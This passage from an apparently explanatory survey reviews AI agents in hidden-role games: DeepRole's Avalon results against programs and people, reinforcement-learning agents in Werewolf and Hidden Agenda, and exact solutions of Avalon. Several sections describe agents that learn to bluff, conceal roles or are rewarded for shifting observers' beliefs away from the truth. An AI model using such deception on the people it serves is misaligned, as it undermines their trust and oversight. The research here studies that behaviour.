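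Merlin benefits from the same calculation. Serrino and colleagues describe a game in which a person played an ordinary resistance role alongside four copies of DeepRole. The person had worked out who the spies were and was exasperated that a teammate kept rejecting teams with no spies. The resistance won, and the teammate turned out to be Merlin. Serrino and colleagues interpret the votes as a deliberate attempt to look ignorant. One game is not enough to establish this, because a strategy that mixes its votes will sometimes reject a good team by chance, but the vote example shows why such a strategy would be useful.

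DeepRole bluffs by the standard that a program's choice must depend on what its opponents don't know. Its belief formula describes an observer who knows exactly how often DeepRole's spies play "success" and draws the correct conclusion. Such an observer can still end up with a false belief in a particular game, as Sobel's definition allows, but is right on average. DeepRole therefore doesn't look for tricks that work only on gullible people, and its estimate of what real opponents believe may be wrong.

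DeepRole's program doesn't label moves as honest or dishonest. Playing a "success" card is the same action for a spy as for a loyal player, and the same procedure calculates its probability. The logs contain no false role claims to search for, but anyone can look for deception in the belief by reading its 60 probabilities after each move. A researcher who knows the true roles could compare the probability the belief assigns to them after DeepRole's actual move with the probability it would have assigned after the alternative move.

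## DeepRole's results against programs and people, 2019

Serrino and colleagues judged DeepRole mainly by how often it won, in simulated games against five other programs and in online games with people.

### The five rival programs

One rival played at random. Another, LogicBot, followed rules that the researchers drew from their own experience playing Avalon with people. It kept a list of all the role assignments that fitted what it had seen. On the resistance side, it picked one at random and proposed teams or voted as if that assignment were true. As a spy, it proposed teams at random, voted the opposite way to resistance players, and guessed at random who Merlin was.

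A third opponent used CFR as older poker programs had, working out a full strategy in advance for a simplified game. It treated two situations as the same if they matched in the player's role and private knowledge, the round, and the players' records of joining and proposing failed missions. Serrino and colleagues trained it for six million iterations, until its results in self-play got worse. The last two opponents were the single-observer and multiple-observer tree searches, with 10,000 simulations per move.

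These opponents did little to test DeepRole's ability to deceive or to see through deception. A Merlin has no reason to hide from an Assassin who guesses at random. Plain tree searchers don't bluff, and Serrino and colleagues don't mention giving them the inference and self-determinization that Whitehouse added.

To compare DeepRole with a rival, Serrino and colleagues filled four of the five seats with zero to four copies of DeepRole and the rest with copies of the rival. They then measured how often the fifth player won when it was DeepRole and when it was the rival. They simulated more than 20,000 games for each mix, so the sampling error in a win rate was typically half a percentage point or less.

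In most mixes, the fifth player did better as DeepRole than as the rival program. The exceptions all had three or four copies of the rival among the other four players. This is probably because DeepRole interprets votes by assuming that everyone follows the strategy it has calculated, which is less accurate when most of the others are a different program.

### An evolutionary comparison

Serrino and colleagues treated the choice of program as a game in itself, rather than ranking the programs with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. Elo ratings can't predict results when strategies beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. (The paper swaps the words "transitive" and "intransitive", but the example makes the meaning clear.)

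Serrino and colleagues compared DeepRole, LogicBot and the simplified CFR program using the replicator dynamic, a model from evolutionary theory. In the model, each member of a population chooses a program, and members gradually switch to whatever wins more often against the current mix. A population playing only DeepRole was an equilibrium, meaning that no member could gain by switching, and more of the possible starting mixes led to it than to any other equilibrium. A population that started with too few copies of DeepRole could settle at a different one. The tree searches needed too much computing time to include, so the researchers compared DeepRole with each of them separately. In those comparisons, the only equilibrium was for everybody to play DeepRole.

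Serrino and colleagues used the same method to check whether their additions to DeepStack's design had helped. In one altered version of DeepRole, a DeepStack-style layer replaced the layer that estimates the resistance's chance of winning under each role assignment. Another version lacked both that layer and the deduction step, which sets the belief in impossible role assignments to zero. The full program was the strongest of the three, and the version without deduction was the weakest. They did not test a version that lacked only the deduction step, so the experiment can't show how much that step adds to the full program.

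The experiments also varied how long DeepRole planned before each move, using 10, 30 or 100 replays. More of the starting mixes converged on versions with more replays, but all three were stable, so at a table where everybody else used 10 replays, a player gained nothing by using 100. The extra planning probably didn't help because of the coordination problem that MacQueen and Wright describe, in which a good strategy does badly because teammates are following a different one.

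### The games on ProAvalon.com

ProAvalon.com is a website where people play Avalon in groups of five to ten, with a public text chat. Serrino and colleagues connected DeepRole to the site and collected 2,189 games that mixed people and programs. All the people knew which players were programs. They could chat freely, but DeepRole wrote no messages and ignored the ones it received.

The main results compare a person with DeepRole as the fifth player at a table of four. They are win rates in percent, with the standard error (the typical size of a chance error) after each and the number of results in brackets:

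| | Fifth player is DeepRole | Fifth player is a person |
|---|---|---|
| **Four copies of DeepRole, overall** | 46.9 ± 0.6 (7,500) | 38.8 ± 1.3 (1,451) |
| As resistance | 34.4 ± 0.7 (4,500) | 25.6 ± 1.5 (856) |
| As spy | 65.6 ± 0.9 (3,000) | 57.8 ± 2.0 (595) |
| **Four people, overall** | 60.0 ± 5.5 (80) | 48.1 ± 1.2 (1,675) |
| As resistance | 51.4 ± 8.2 (37) | 40.3 ± 1.5 (1,005) |
| As spy | 67.4 ± 7.1 (43) | 59.7 ± 1.9 (670) |

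The large numbers in brackets count players' results rather than games. When all five players were of the same kind, each game added five results, so the 7,500 results come from 1,500 games and the 1,675 from 335. The table covers 1,531 of the 2,189 mixed games. The other 658 presumably had two or three copies of DeepRole.

When all the players are of one kind, the overall figure depends only on which side wins. If the resistance wins a share r of the games, the average player wins 0.4 + 0.2r of them. The 46.9% for DeepRole and 48.1% for people therefore don't mean that people played better. They mean that the resistance won 34.4% of the games among copies of DeepRole and 40.3% of the games among people. (Carminati and colleagues later solved small versions of Avalon exactly, which gives a yardstick for the 34.4%.)

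### Did DeepRole outperform people?

DeepRole "consistently outperformed human players" as both teammate and opponent in more than 4,000 rounds of Avalon, according to MIT News' *Bot can beat humans in multiplayer hidden-role games*. Serrino told MIT that "bots are better partners". One of three published reviews of Serrino and colleagues' paper calls DeepRole the first method to surpass human performance in a multiplayer game with hidden actions.

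The evidence is strong for tables with four copies of DeepRole. A person in the fifth seat won 8.1 percentage points less often than DeepRole did in that seat, a gap of more than five standard errors. The gap was also well over three standard errors in each of the two roles.

But this comparison favours DeepRole, because its copies all follow the same strategy and can read each other's votes correctly. A person at the same table can't talk to anyone, and their DeepRole teammates misinterpret any vote that doesn't fit that strategy. The result shows that a person was a worse partner for DeepRole than another copy was, but it doesn't show that people are worse at Avalon.

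The games with four people are a fairer test, and there were only 80 of them. To see whether a gap could be luck, divide it by the combined standard error of the two win rates:

(60.0 − 48.1) / √(5.5² + 1.2²) ≈ 2.1.

Researchers usually look for a gap of at least about two standard errors, which chance alone would produce about one time in 20. The overall gap just meets that threshold, but the gaps in the separate roles don't, at about 1.3 standard errors for the resistance and 1.0 for spies.

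DeepRole was also lucky in its roles. Two players in five are spies, so it should have been a spy in about 32 of the 80 games, but it was one in 43. Spies win more often than the resistance, so this raised its overall win rate. A person who had been dealt the same roles and won at the usual human rates would have won

37 × 0.403 + 43 × 0.597 ≈ 41

games. DeepRole won 48. Over 80 games chance typically shifts the total by about 4.4 wins, so the lead of seven or so is only about 1.7 standard errors. With the normal mix of roles, DeepRole's win rate would be about 57.8%, or 9.7 points above that of people. The margin of error on this gap runs from slightly below zero to about 21 points.

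DeepRole was therefore probably better than the average person at these tables, but 80 games are too few to be confident. Reliably detecting a ten-point lead would have taken about 200 games. The reviewers did not comment on the sample size.

The claims about teammates and opponents also rest on the same games. When DeepRole joined the resistance, two of the four people were on its side and the other two were spies. If the resistance then won more often, DeepRole was by definition both a better teammate for the first two and a tougher opponent for the spies. Serrino and colleagues did not measure cooperation separately.

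"Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games" acknowledges that the human players' absolute skill could not be measured. It describes them as avid players, which is plausible on a site devoted to the game, but DeepStack had faced poker professionals. The paper also does not report whether the people who chose to play with DeepRole were as good as those in the all-human games. If they were weaker or stronger, the two win rates would differ even if DeepRole played exactly like a person.

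### Playing without talking

Max Kleiman-Weiner, who led the work with Serrino, told MIT News that DeepRole's success was interesting because one might expect such games to need complicated communication. DeepRole clearly competed well without using the chat. However, the four people at the table could still talk to each other, which helps a silent teammate if it leads them to vote for better teams. Testing whether the chat matters would require turning it off for everyone.

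Silence may even have helped DeepRole as a spy. A human spy who says nothing looks suspicious, but people who know a player is a program that can't talk have no reason to suspect it for being silent. DeepRole also never had to keep a story consistent. But it couldn't defend itself or accuse anyone else, and people who played with it repeatedly may have learned its habits. It is hard to say which side these effects favoured overall.

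Serrino called language "definitely the next frontier". West and Fendt (2025) later enabled DeepRole to talk without a language model in *An NLP Interface for Social AI Agents in The Resistance*. Their program, Avalocution, has about 100 sentence templates, each with a required level of confidence. A bot needs 90% confidence to tell another player "I know you're a spy", but only 30% confidence that a team has no spies to say "wow, interesting pick".

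Avalocution takes DeepRole's public belief, removes the role assignments in which the speaker is a spy, and picks a sentence that fits what remains. It does this whatever the speaker's real role is, so spies and Merlin speak as ordinary resistance players would. The program hides their secret knowledge by never using it to choose the sentence, and it doesn't choose lies for their likely effect.

Thirty students each played three games against the talking bots. Of these students, 73% agreed that the bots' messages had influenced their own proposals and votes, and 77% agreed that a person could reasonably have made the bots' proposals and votes. These answers are weak evidence of how well the bots played, because most of the students were beginners. Only one had played more than 25 games of Avalon, and some approved teams that were certain to contain a spy. The bots could not understand anything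 the students said, and several students found the game more like a logic puzzle than a social game.

### Two games with commentary

Some people who played against DeepRole posted videos of their games, and Serrino and colleagues discuss two of them as examples of its style. One is the game in which a Merlin played by DeepRole rejected teams without spies, apparently to look ignorant. The first two missions had failed and the third had succeeded, so one more failure would have lost the game. Even so, teammates of the human player voted against teams without spies for both the fourth and fifth missions.

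This explanation is somewhat doubtful because Serrino and colleagues describe more than one teammate rejecting teams with no spies. The person had only two teammates, Merlin and an ordinary resistance player, so both must have rejected such teams, and the ordinary player had no secret knowledge to hide.

West and Fendt often saw DeepRole's resistance players wait until the last possible moment to propose and approve the right team, even when the spies were obvious to everybody. Both Merlin and ordinary resistance players did this. West and Fendt point out that waiting can't protect Merlin at that stage, because everyone already knows the right team and a sensible Assassin would ignore the votes. The delay can also lose the game, since a player who keeps putting off the right team may approve a bad one by accident.

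A more mundane explanation is that DeepRole counts only wins and losses. If the resistance can approve the right team now or two proposals later and win either way, DeepRole's planner scores both choices the same, while a person would want to approve the team now and move the game along.

West and Fendt also report that DeepRole's resistance players sometimes rejected the fifth proposal of a round, although a majority against it hands the game to the spies. They found its spies "far too quick to reveal themselves" by rejecting that proposal or by approving teams that they would never have approved as resistance players. West and Fendt had modified DeepRole's code to connect it to their own program, so their copy may not have played exactly like the one on ProAvalon.com. If the original had the same habits, its spies won despite sometimes hiding their roles poorly.

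In the other game, a person played Merlin alongside four copies of DeepRole and repeatedly proposed teams without any spies, which experienced players take as a sign that the proposer knows who the spies are. The resistance completed its missions, but DeepRole's Assassin correctly identified the person as Merlin, and the spies won. Serrino and colleagues attribute the correct guess to the person's obvious play.

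That may well be right, since an improbable run of clean proposals is the kind of evidence that DeepRole's belief formula would take into account. But an Assassin who guesses at random is right one time in three. *Training an Assassin AI for The Resistance* (Chuchro, 2022) reports that human Assassins on ProAvalon.com were right 44.8% of the time in five-player games. Those games had two extra roles, so the figure may not apply exactly to the version DeepRole played. The roles were Percival, a resistance player who gets a clue about who Merlin is, and Morgana, a spy who looks like Merlin to Percival.

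Chuchro also trained a simple classifier on four facts about each player: how many of their votes were correct, how many of their proposals were correct, whether their first proposal was correct, and whether they were the first to propose the entirely correct team. The classifier found Merlin 45.9% of the time, so Merlin's knowledge can give the role away, but not reliably. On one test set of 455 games, the classifier and the human Assassins were both right in 96, about the number expected if their successes were unrelated. The Assassins were presumably using other clues, perhaps from the chat, which the data did not include.

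### Reading DeepRole's beliefs

Serrino and colleagues plotted the probability DeepRole gave to the real pair of spies, since its belief can be read at any point in a game. An ordinary resistance player starts by giving that pair a one in six chance. In games where DeepRole joined four people and played for the resistance, its probability rose quickly towards certainty when three missions succeeded, even though it had never trained on human games. When three missions failed, it often had not identified the spies. The graphs can cover at most the 37 games DeepRole played for the resistance.

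Serrino and colleagues also had DeepRole follow games between five people from the seat of a resistance player, without making any decisions. The probability again rose as the game went on, and rose faster in games with three successful missions. They suggest that those games contained more informative evidence. This is not obvious, because only a failed mission can rule out possible pairs of spies. It seems at least as likely that missions succeeded because the players had already identified the spies and voted in ways that showed it.

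The graphs come closer to measuring deception than the win rates do, because they show whether a player believed the truth. But they track only DeepRole's beliefs, so at most they show how well people misled the program. How well it misled people is the more interesting question. If the probability of the real pair stays near one in six, people may not have misled DeepRole at all, since it may just have lacked evidence. The graphs also don't show what probability it would have assigned after a different move.

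Win rates are even weaker evidence of deception, as in the AIWolf contest, because spies can also win through well-timed sabotage, poor play by the resistance or a lucky guess by the Assassin. The commented games show particular moves that look like deception, but not how often DeepRole made the same moves when it had nothing to hide.

Serrino and colleagues released data that could be used to test how well DeepRole hid Merlin from people. In the 1,451 games with one person and four copies of DeepRole, the person should have been the Assassin about 290 times. When three missions succeeded in those games, the person had to guess which of three copies of DeepRole was Merlin. If people guessed correctly more than a third of the time, DeepRole's votes were giving Merlin away. A rate close to a third would suggest that DeepRole hid Merlin well, and only a rate clearly below a third would suggest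 that it led people to suspect the wrong player.

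## Reinforcement learning agents that signalled or stayed silent, 2021 to 2022

Serrino and colleagues trained DeepRole without human games, but the program planned each move during play. In 2021 and 2022, three other groups published agents that played hidden-role games without planning. They used reinforcement learning, in which a neural network plays a very large number of games and gradually learns to repeat whatever earned it a reward. Carminati and colleagues point out that this kind of work has no theoretical guarantees and usually doesn't let the players communicate.

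Researchers using reinforcement learning can reward an agent only for winning and see whether it starts to deceive, or they can reward deception itself.

### Werewolf with meaningless symbols

*RLupus* (Brandizzi, Grossi and Iocchi, 2021) lets Werewolf players send signals that have no agreed meaning, unlike AIWolf's coded statements, which each mean something fixed, such as "I am the seer". Each signal is a row of numbers. The researchers set its length and the number of possible symbols before training, and the agents have to find a use for it. A row of nine symbols with two possible values each allows 512 different signals.

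The game has only ordinary villagers and werewolves. The number of werewolves is the square root of the number of players, rounded down, so a game with nine players has three werewolves and a game with 21 has four. Play begins with a night, when the werewolves kill a villager. Each day, every player sends one signal that all the others can see, and then everybody votes.

These rules are very hard on a small village. After the first night of a nine-player game, five villagers face three werewolves, and a single wrong vote loses the game. A village that votes blindly therefore wins

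3/8 × 2/6 × 1/4 = 1/32

of its games, or about 3.1%. With 21 players the village can afford some mistakes, and blind voting wins 11.6%.

The villagers learned by proximal policy optimization, a standard method that makes rewarded actions more likely but limits how much the network can change at each step. *Conversational Agents in Human-Machine Interaction* (Brandizzi, 2024) describes a version in which a villager gains 25 points if its team wins and loses 25 if it doesn't. It also loses five points for dying, one for each day, and a little for voting for someone the village doesn't execute. This last penalty pushes the villagers to vote together.

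The werewolves did not learn at all. In the main experiments they picked their targets at random. The villagers won the following shares of their games:

| What each player could send | 9 players | 21 players |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.4% | 42% |
| One bit | 19% | 25% |
| Nine bits | 45% | 98% |
| 21 bits | not reported | 94% |
| One symbol, with as many values as players | 21% | 72% |
| As many symbols as players, each with as many values | 19% | 61% |

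Villagers who couldn't signal did far better than chance in the large game (42% against 11.6%). They could still see how everybody had voted, and these games lasted nearly eight days on average. Villagers who have learned to vote together probably stand out from werewolves who vote at random, and with 21 players, the villagers have enough days to notice the difference.

A village of nine has no time to learn from past votes, because one miss loses the game. Without signals, its first vote is a guess with a 3/8 chance of hitting a werewolf, so silent villagers could never win more than 37.5% of games. When they could signal with nine bits, they won 45%, so the signals must have helped them find a werewolf before the first vote.

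### Why one bit did so little

Signals that could carry more information did not always help the villagers. Villagers won only 19% of nine-player games with signals of nine symbols with nine values each, which can carry much more information than nine bits. In the 21-player game, villagers with one bit did worse than villagers with no signals. Brandizzi suggests that they had not explored the game enough during training and got stuck with a poor strategy.

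A rough calculation supports this explanation. Suppose all the villagers in a nine-player game always send 1, while each werewolf sends 0 or 1 at random. Any player who ever sends 0 must be a werewolf. If the villagers remember who has sent 0, vote together against one of those players, and guess only when there are none left, they win about 69% of their games. The trained villagers won 19% with a one-bit channel, so the channel allowed a much better strategy than the one they learned.

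### A password instead of a language

In *Emergent Password Signalling in the Game of Werewolf*, Lipinski, Sobey and colleagues (2022) studied what the villagers' signals meant, which Brandizzi and colleagues had not done. They found that successful villagers had hardly any language. These villagers all sent the same signal as a password and voted out players who failed to send it. Lipinski (2025) reports in *Temporal Dynamics in Emergent Communication* that almost all successful groups used a single signal at least 90% of the time.

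A longer signal can help because it makes the password harder to match by chance. A werewolf that signals at random matches a one-bit password half the time, but a nine-bit password once in 512 tries on average.

When Lipinski re-ran the experiment, the villagers in games with nine players and nine bits won 99% of the time in the best run and 78% on average, compared with 45% originally. Lipinski suspects that the original agents had not finished learning. The standard deviation between runs was 32 percentage points, and 27 points with 21 players and nine bits. If runs with one bit varied as much, chance alone could explain the drop from 42% to 25%.

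Lipinski also let the players exchange several signals before each vote. With more rounds of signals, villagers needed fewer training games to reach a 75% win rate. But their average win rate fell, probably because each game took longer to simulate, leaving time for fewer games.

### What the fixed werewolves leave open

Because everyone can see the password, a werewolf that could learn would start sending it too. The werewolves in RLupus couldn't change their behaviour, whereas those in Kajiwara and colleagues' 2014 Q-learning simulations for AIWolf could learn which roles to fake.

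The villagers' results also depended on which fixed rule the werewolves followed. Brandizzi and colleagues tried three rules in the nine-player game:

| Werewolves' rule | Villagers' wins without signals | Villagers' wins with one bit |
|---|---|---|
| Choose targets at random | 4.4% | 19% |
| All choose the same target | 3% | 8% |
| Sometimes take revenge on villagers who voted against a werewolf | 12% | 40% |

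Taking revenge is closer to what a person might do than voting at random, but it worked badly for the werewolves. According to Brandizzi, this was because it gave the villagers a pattern to recognise. Voting together also creates a pattern, but three united werewolves have enough votes to win before the villagers can make much use of it.

When Lipinski let both sides learn, each won about half of the games and the villagers showed no clear strategy. Lipinski left these experiments out of the main study because the learning may have been unstable. A 50% win rate is surprisingly good for the village. Braverman and colleagues' proof implies that werewolves that copied the villagers perfectly would have limited them to the blind-voting win rate of 3.1% or 11.6%, so the learning werewolves were still far from perfect imitators.

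RLupus shows that agents can learn to coordinate through symbols and to detect players who behave differently. It provides no evidence about whether agents can learn to lie, since the agents that learned had nothing to hide. Brandizzi accepts that they used the code to identify and exclude "non-learning agents", which in this game happened to be the werewolves. A person who joined as a villager wouldn't know the code either, and the others would presumably vote them out.

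### A reward for misleading others

*Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser, 2022) differs from RLupus in training agents on the side with something to hide and rewarding them for hiding it. In its game, Rescue the General, a blue team tries to rescue a general, a red team tries to stop them, and a green team has a goal of its own. Blue players need to cooperate but don't know who is on their team. Aitchison and colleagues dropped a voting system from the game, so players can't vote out a suspect as they can in Werewolf.

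To reward deception, the researchers had to calculate what an action would lead others to believe. They assumed an observer that, like DeepRole, updates its belief about a player's role according to how likely a player in each role would be to take that action.

A red agent earned a bonus on top of the normal game reward when its action shifted this belief away from its true role. The other teams received no such bonus.

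For example, suppose an observer considers a player equally likely to be red, green or blue. The player then does something that red players do 10% of the time, green players 20% and blue players 50%. The probability that the player is red falls from 1/3 to

10 / (10 + 20 + 50) = 12.5%.

A red agent that chooses this action would therefore earn a bonus. But if red agents start choosing it 50% of the time too, the action raises the probability of red to 50/120, or about 42%. As long as the model is kept up to date with how red agents play, they can't keep earning the bonus by repeating the same action. The same effect limits bluffing in DeepRole.

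The bonus lowered the probability that blue players gave to the true roles from 0.707 to 0.617, and the red team's average score rose from −8.71 to −7.21. The red agents' behaviour therefore counts as deception in the sense used for these games.

Neither effect was large. Blue players were still right more often than not, and red still lost points on average. Some of the higher score may also simply reflect faster learning. An agent rewarded only for the result of a game has to work out which of its many actions mattered. A bonus tied to single actions gives it feedback much sooner, which can speed up learning whatever the bonus is for.

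Green agents were rewarded only for success in the game and still learned to deceive, but red agents without the bonus did not. The red team may have been losing too consistently to find out that hiding its role would help.

### Five agents on a spaceship

In the video game *Among Us*, impostors sabotage a spaceship's crew while pretending to be part of it. *Hidden Agenda* (Kopparapu, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2022) introduced a simpler version in which one agent is the impostor and four are crewmates. The agents cannot write or speak, so they can judge each other only by their movements and votes.

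The game takes place on a grid of 40 by 31 squares, but each agent sees only an 11 by 11 window, mostly in front of it. Crewmates carry fuel cells, at most two at a time, from rooms near the corners to the centre of the ship. The impostor has a short-range beam that freezes a crewmate for the rest of the game.

Voting starts every 200 time steps, or as soon as a crewmate outside the beam's range sees the impostor use it. The players then have 25 steps to vote, abstain or change their minds, and at each step they see everybody's votes from the step before. A player with at least half of the active players' votes at the last step goes to jail.

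The crewmates win if they deliver enough fuel or jail the impostor. The impostor wins when only one crewmate is still active. Each agent on the winning side receives 4 points, and each on the losing side loses 4. During play, crewmates also earn 0.25 for picking up or delivering fuel, and the impostor earns 1 for each crewmate it freezes, but no reward is based directly on what any agent believes.

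Kopparapu and colleagues trained two kinds of agent. One was a standard design with a memory of what it had seen. The other received two kinds of extra help during training:

- The part of the network that estimates how well the agent is doing could see everyone's real role and distance. This made the feedback on the agent's actions less noisy.
- The agent also had to predict every player's role from its own memory, and training corrected its mistakes.

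Neither kind of agent could see the hidden roles while playing. The researchers trained each kind ten times, for a billion time steps per run.

### Three ways the training could settle

All ten runs with the standard agent ended with the impostor usually winning by freezing the crewmates. With the extra help, the impostor won mainly by freezing in five runs, the crewmates won by voting in three, and they won mainly by delivering fuel in the other two.

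Kopparapu and colleagues call these patterns equilibria but say they do not mean the term in its game-theoretic sense. They did not rule out that a player could gain by changing strategy. The patterns lasted because, once one side won quickly and often, the other side had too little success to learn from.

The pattern a run reached seems to have depended on how well the crewmates could identify the impostor. In the runs that crewmates went on to win, their errors in predicting roles fell sharply early in training. In the runs where they won by delivering fuel, they also worked in pairs. Over ten test games, paired crewmates tended to stay close together and cast the same final vote. A pair is riskier to attack, because if the impostor freezes one crewmate, the other can see it and start a vote.

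These results may depend on the rules and rewards used. The researchers tried several versions of them, with one training run for each, and chose the version that produced the most varied strategies. Ten runs are also too few to say how common each pattern would be.

### How the impostors behaved

All the impostors learned to freeze crewmates, and some learned to freeze only crewmates who were alone. This prevents a vote because nobody else sees the beam, and it leaves the other players with less evidence about who the impostor is. It is concealment, but it is not clearly deception in the sense used for these games, because the other crewmates don't come to believe anything false.

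There is some indirect evidence that impostors also became harder to recognise. Crewmates learned to predict roles much faster in the runs they won, but by the end of training they made similar errors in all three patterns. Kopparapu and colleagues presume that the impostors had improved, but the crewmates in the other runs may also have caught up. Comparing how impostors and crewmates moved would have been a more direct test.

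One game that the researchers describe shows how hard it is to interpret an impostor's behaviour:

1. The impostor, in orange, stayed close to the pink crewmate and fired at it, but missed. Somebody saw the beam, and the game moved to a vote.
2. Most votes went to orange or pink, apparently because the others couldn't tell which of the two had fired. They jailed pink, who was innocent.
3. The impostor then followed the green crewmate, fired and missed again. Green voted for the impostor at once and kept to that vote almost throughout.
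4. The impostor first voted for green and then switched to blue, who was wasting a vote on pink, already in jail. Purple finally joined green against the impostor, and the crewmates won.

A person who voted like this impostor would seem to be accusing their accuser and then looking for an easier target. The researchers present their account as an interpretation after the fact, and one game can't show why the agent changed its vote. The impostor benefited from a false belief in the first vote, but it was in that position because it had missed a shot.

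Another complication is that the same network played the impostor in every game of a training run, and the same four networks played the crewmates. Their colours changed from game to game, but the crewmates could still learn that impostor's habits, much as RLupus villagers learned to recognise werewolves that never sent the password. Researchers would have to test the crewmates with an unfamiliar impostor to find out whether they had learned to recognise impostors in general. Hidden Agenda later became one of the environments in *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a collection built for testing trained agents with unfamiliar partners and opponents.

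### Whether deception needs its own reward

In RLupus, the werewolves received no training, so they could not have learned to deceive from rewards. Aitchison and colleagues rewarded red agents directly for misleading others. In Hidden Agenda, deception could earn an impostor more reward only by helping it freeze more crewmates or win more games.

The results suggest that a reward for winning teaches agents to deceive only when their opponents try to infer their roles. In Hidden Agenda, crewmates of the standard design were so easy to beat that an impostor had little reason to hide. Crewmates did not win reliably in any run until the researchers trained them specifically to predict roles. Whitehouse's spies in The Resistance likewise had no need to bluff until the loyal players made inferences from the spies' moves.

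But stronger opponents can also prevent an agent from learning to deceive, because an agent that loses almost every game rarely discovers that a deception works. This may have happened to the red agents without a bonus, and Kopparapu and colleagues give the same reason for the losing side's failure to adapt in their runs. An agent rewarded only for winning therefore seems most likely to learn deception when its opponents are good enough to punish open play but can still be fooled.

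Rewarding deception directly avoids this problem, because the agent can earn the reward even in games it loses. It also makes deception easier to measure, since researchers must specify in advance what counts as a misled observer. But the agent may learn to mislead others even when this doesn't help its team. For example, a red agent could earn the reward by convincing everyone it is blue, then lose the game by letting them rescue the general. Researchers must choose how much weight to give this reward relative to the game's result, so the amount of deception they observe partly reflects that choice.

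## Exact solutions of Avalon, 2018 to 2023

Solving a game means computing its equilibrium value, the share of games a team wins when it plays its best strategy against opponents who respond as well as they can. Win rates from practice games measure only how one set of players did against another, so they can't be used to tell how well either side could have done.

In *Solving avalon with whispering* (2018), the AI researcher Paul Christiano looked for ways Merlin could tell the other loyal players who the spies are without the spies understanding. According to Carminati and colleagues, Christiano assumed that any two players could whisper to each other undetected, and calculated the values of the simplest versions of the game by hand. With five players, the resistance can win 2/3 of its games if Merlin is present and 3/10 if nobody has a special role.

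### Sharing what Merlin knows

The resistance can't do better than 2/3 because the Assassin can always name one of the three loyal players at random. To reach 2/3, it has to guarantee three successful missions without giving the Assassin any clue. Ben (2017), in *Mechanically Solving Avalon*, a blog post from the year before Christiano's, describes a method that needs only pen and paper:

1. Everybody secretly writes a list. Merlin names the three loyal players, the other loyal players write gibberish, and the spies write whatever they like.
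2. The players shuffle the lists.
3. They choose teams from one readable list until a mission fails, then switch to another.

Two spies can add at most two false lists, so at most two missions fail and the other three succeed. The spies learn nothing from Merlin's list, because they already know who is loyal and can't tell which loyal player wrote it. The same method gives the loyal players a 3/4 chance of winning with six players, four of whom are loyal. It fails with seven, because three spies can write three false lists.

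An online discussion from 2014, *If players are able to discuss strategy before playing Avalon*, contains an earlier solution that uses encryption. The user MWilliams suggested that the players exchange keys in public so that each pair could send messages only they could read. Merlin would reveal himself to the loyal players and deny being Merlin to the spies. Another user replied that the spies could all pose as Merlin and accuse the player they suspected of being the real one. With five players, however, this produces only two false lists. Others objected that the scheme broke the rules or the spirit of the game, and MWilliams agreed that playing this way would be "dreadfully boring and pointless".

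### When nobody knows the spies

The resistance does much worse without Merlin. Johansson's *Optimal Strategies for The Resistance* gives a short proof that the resistance has a 3/10 chance of winning with five players, when the five missions need teams of two, three, two, three and three.

The resistance picks two players to trust, say players 1 and 2. It sends them on both two-person missions, and adds players 3, 4 and 5 in turn for the three-person missions. Three of the ten possible pairs contain no spy. If players 1 and 2 are both loyal, both two-person missions succeed, and so does the three-person mission that adds the last loyal player. The resistance therefore wins at least 3/10 of its games, whatever the spies do.

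The spies can hold the resistance's chance of winning to exactly 3/10. They let two-person missions succeed, sabotage every three-person mission they are on, and otherwise propose and vote as loyal players would. The resistance then has three attempts to find the one all-loyal trio among the ten possible. It learns from a failed mission only that the trio included a spy, provided that two spies on the same team play just one "fail" card between them.

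The players can agree to trust players 1 and 2 before anyone has a role, so this strategy works without talking during the game. Carminati and colleagues found the same value of 3/10 when players could message each other privately. Communication therefore doesn't help the resistance against perfect spies in this version. Arguing about who the spies are can help only if the spies behave differently from loyal players.

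Johansson reports from experience that the resistance wins much more than 3/10 of games played in person, because people find it hard to act the same way in both roles. Programs had the same problem. Whitehouse's best bluffing spies won 37% of their games against loyal players who drew inferences, whereas spies who imitated those loyal players exactly and followed Johansson's rule for missions would have won at least 70%.

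### Best play for a team that does not know its members

Carminati and colleagues wanted a definition of best play that would cover all hidden-role games. The usual definition, Nash equilibrium, requires only that no player can do better by changing their own strategy alone. Suppose all five Avalon players reject every proposal, so that the spies win under DeepRole's rules. This is a Nash equilibrium because one approval is not a majority, so no loyal player can change the result alone. But the three loyal players would do better if they all approved teams.

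In other team games, researchers often avoid this problem by letting each team agree on a joint plan in private before play begins. That makes no sense in a hidden-role game, because the players don't yet know who their teammates will be.

Carminati and colleagues instead split each player into a loyal self and a disloyal self, which turns five-player Avalon into a game with ten players on two fixed teams. The deal determines which self acts in each seat, and the others see the player's actions without knowing which self is acting. The five loyal selves can choose a joint strategy before the deal. That strategy is a hidden-role equilibrium if it does as well as possible against disloyal selves who know it and play their best response.

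Carminati and colleagues also define a version in which one adversary controls all the disloyal players. This is the worst case for the majority, but they prove that it makes no difference in the five- and six-player versions of Avalon they solved, where the spies know each other's roles.

The majority has to commit to its strategy first. The order matters here, unlike in an ordinary two-player zero-sum game, where the value is the same whichever side commits first. If the spies committed first, the loyal players could choose a long random password and all announce it at the start. The spies could not have planned for it and would give themselves away, so the game would be no harder than one with public roles. The villagers in RLupus had this advantage, because they learned their password against werewolves whose behaviour was fixed.

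The definition is pessimistic because it assumes the spies know the majority's whole plan, which real spies rarely do. The equilibrium value is the win rate the majority can guarantee, and the majority may win more often against weaker opponents.

### A mediator made of cryptography

The loyal players could communicate in endless ways, and nobody could check them all. Carminati and colleagues avoid this by imagining a mediator whom everybody knows to be loyal. Before each move:

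1. Loyal players privately tell the mediator everything they have observed. Disloyal players may report anything.
2. The mediator, who doesn't know for certain who is loyal, privately recommends a move to each player.
3. Loyal players follow the recommendation, and disloyal players do as they like.

No other way of communicating gives the loyal players a better result, because the mediator can carry out any other plan for them by simulation. It simulates each player, passes messages between the simulated players, and recommends to each real player the move their simulated version chooses.

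The disloyal players' useful options are also limited. A message that no loyal player could have sent exposes its sender, so the best liar avoids such messages. For example, a spy can claim to be Merlin and name two innocent players as spies, but gains nothing by naming three, since everybody knows there are two. Brand reached a similar conclusion for Mafia with one mafioso and one detective. The mafioso's best strategy is to follow the villagers' procedure exactly by day and choose a victim at random by night.

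The result is a two-player zero-sum game between the mediator and a single adversary. CFR is guaranteed to approach an equilibrium in such a game, and linear programming can find the exact solution.

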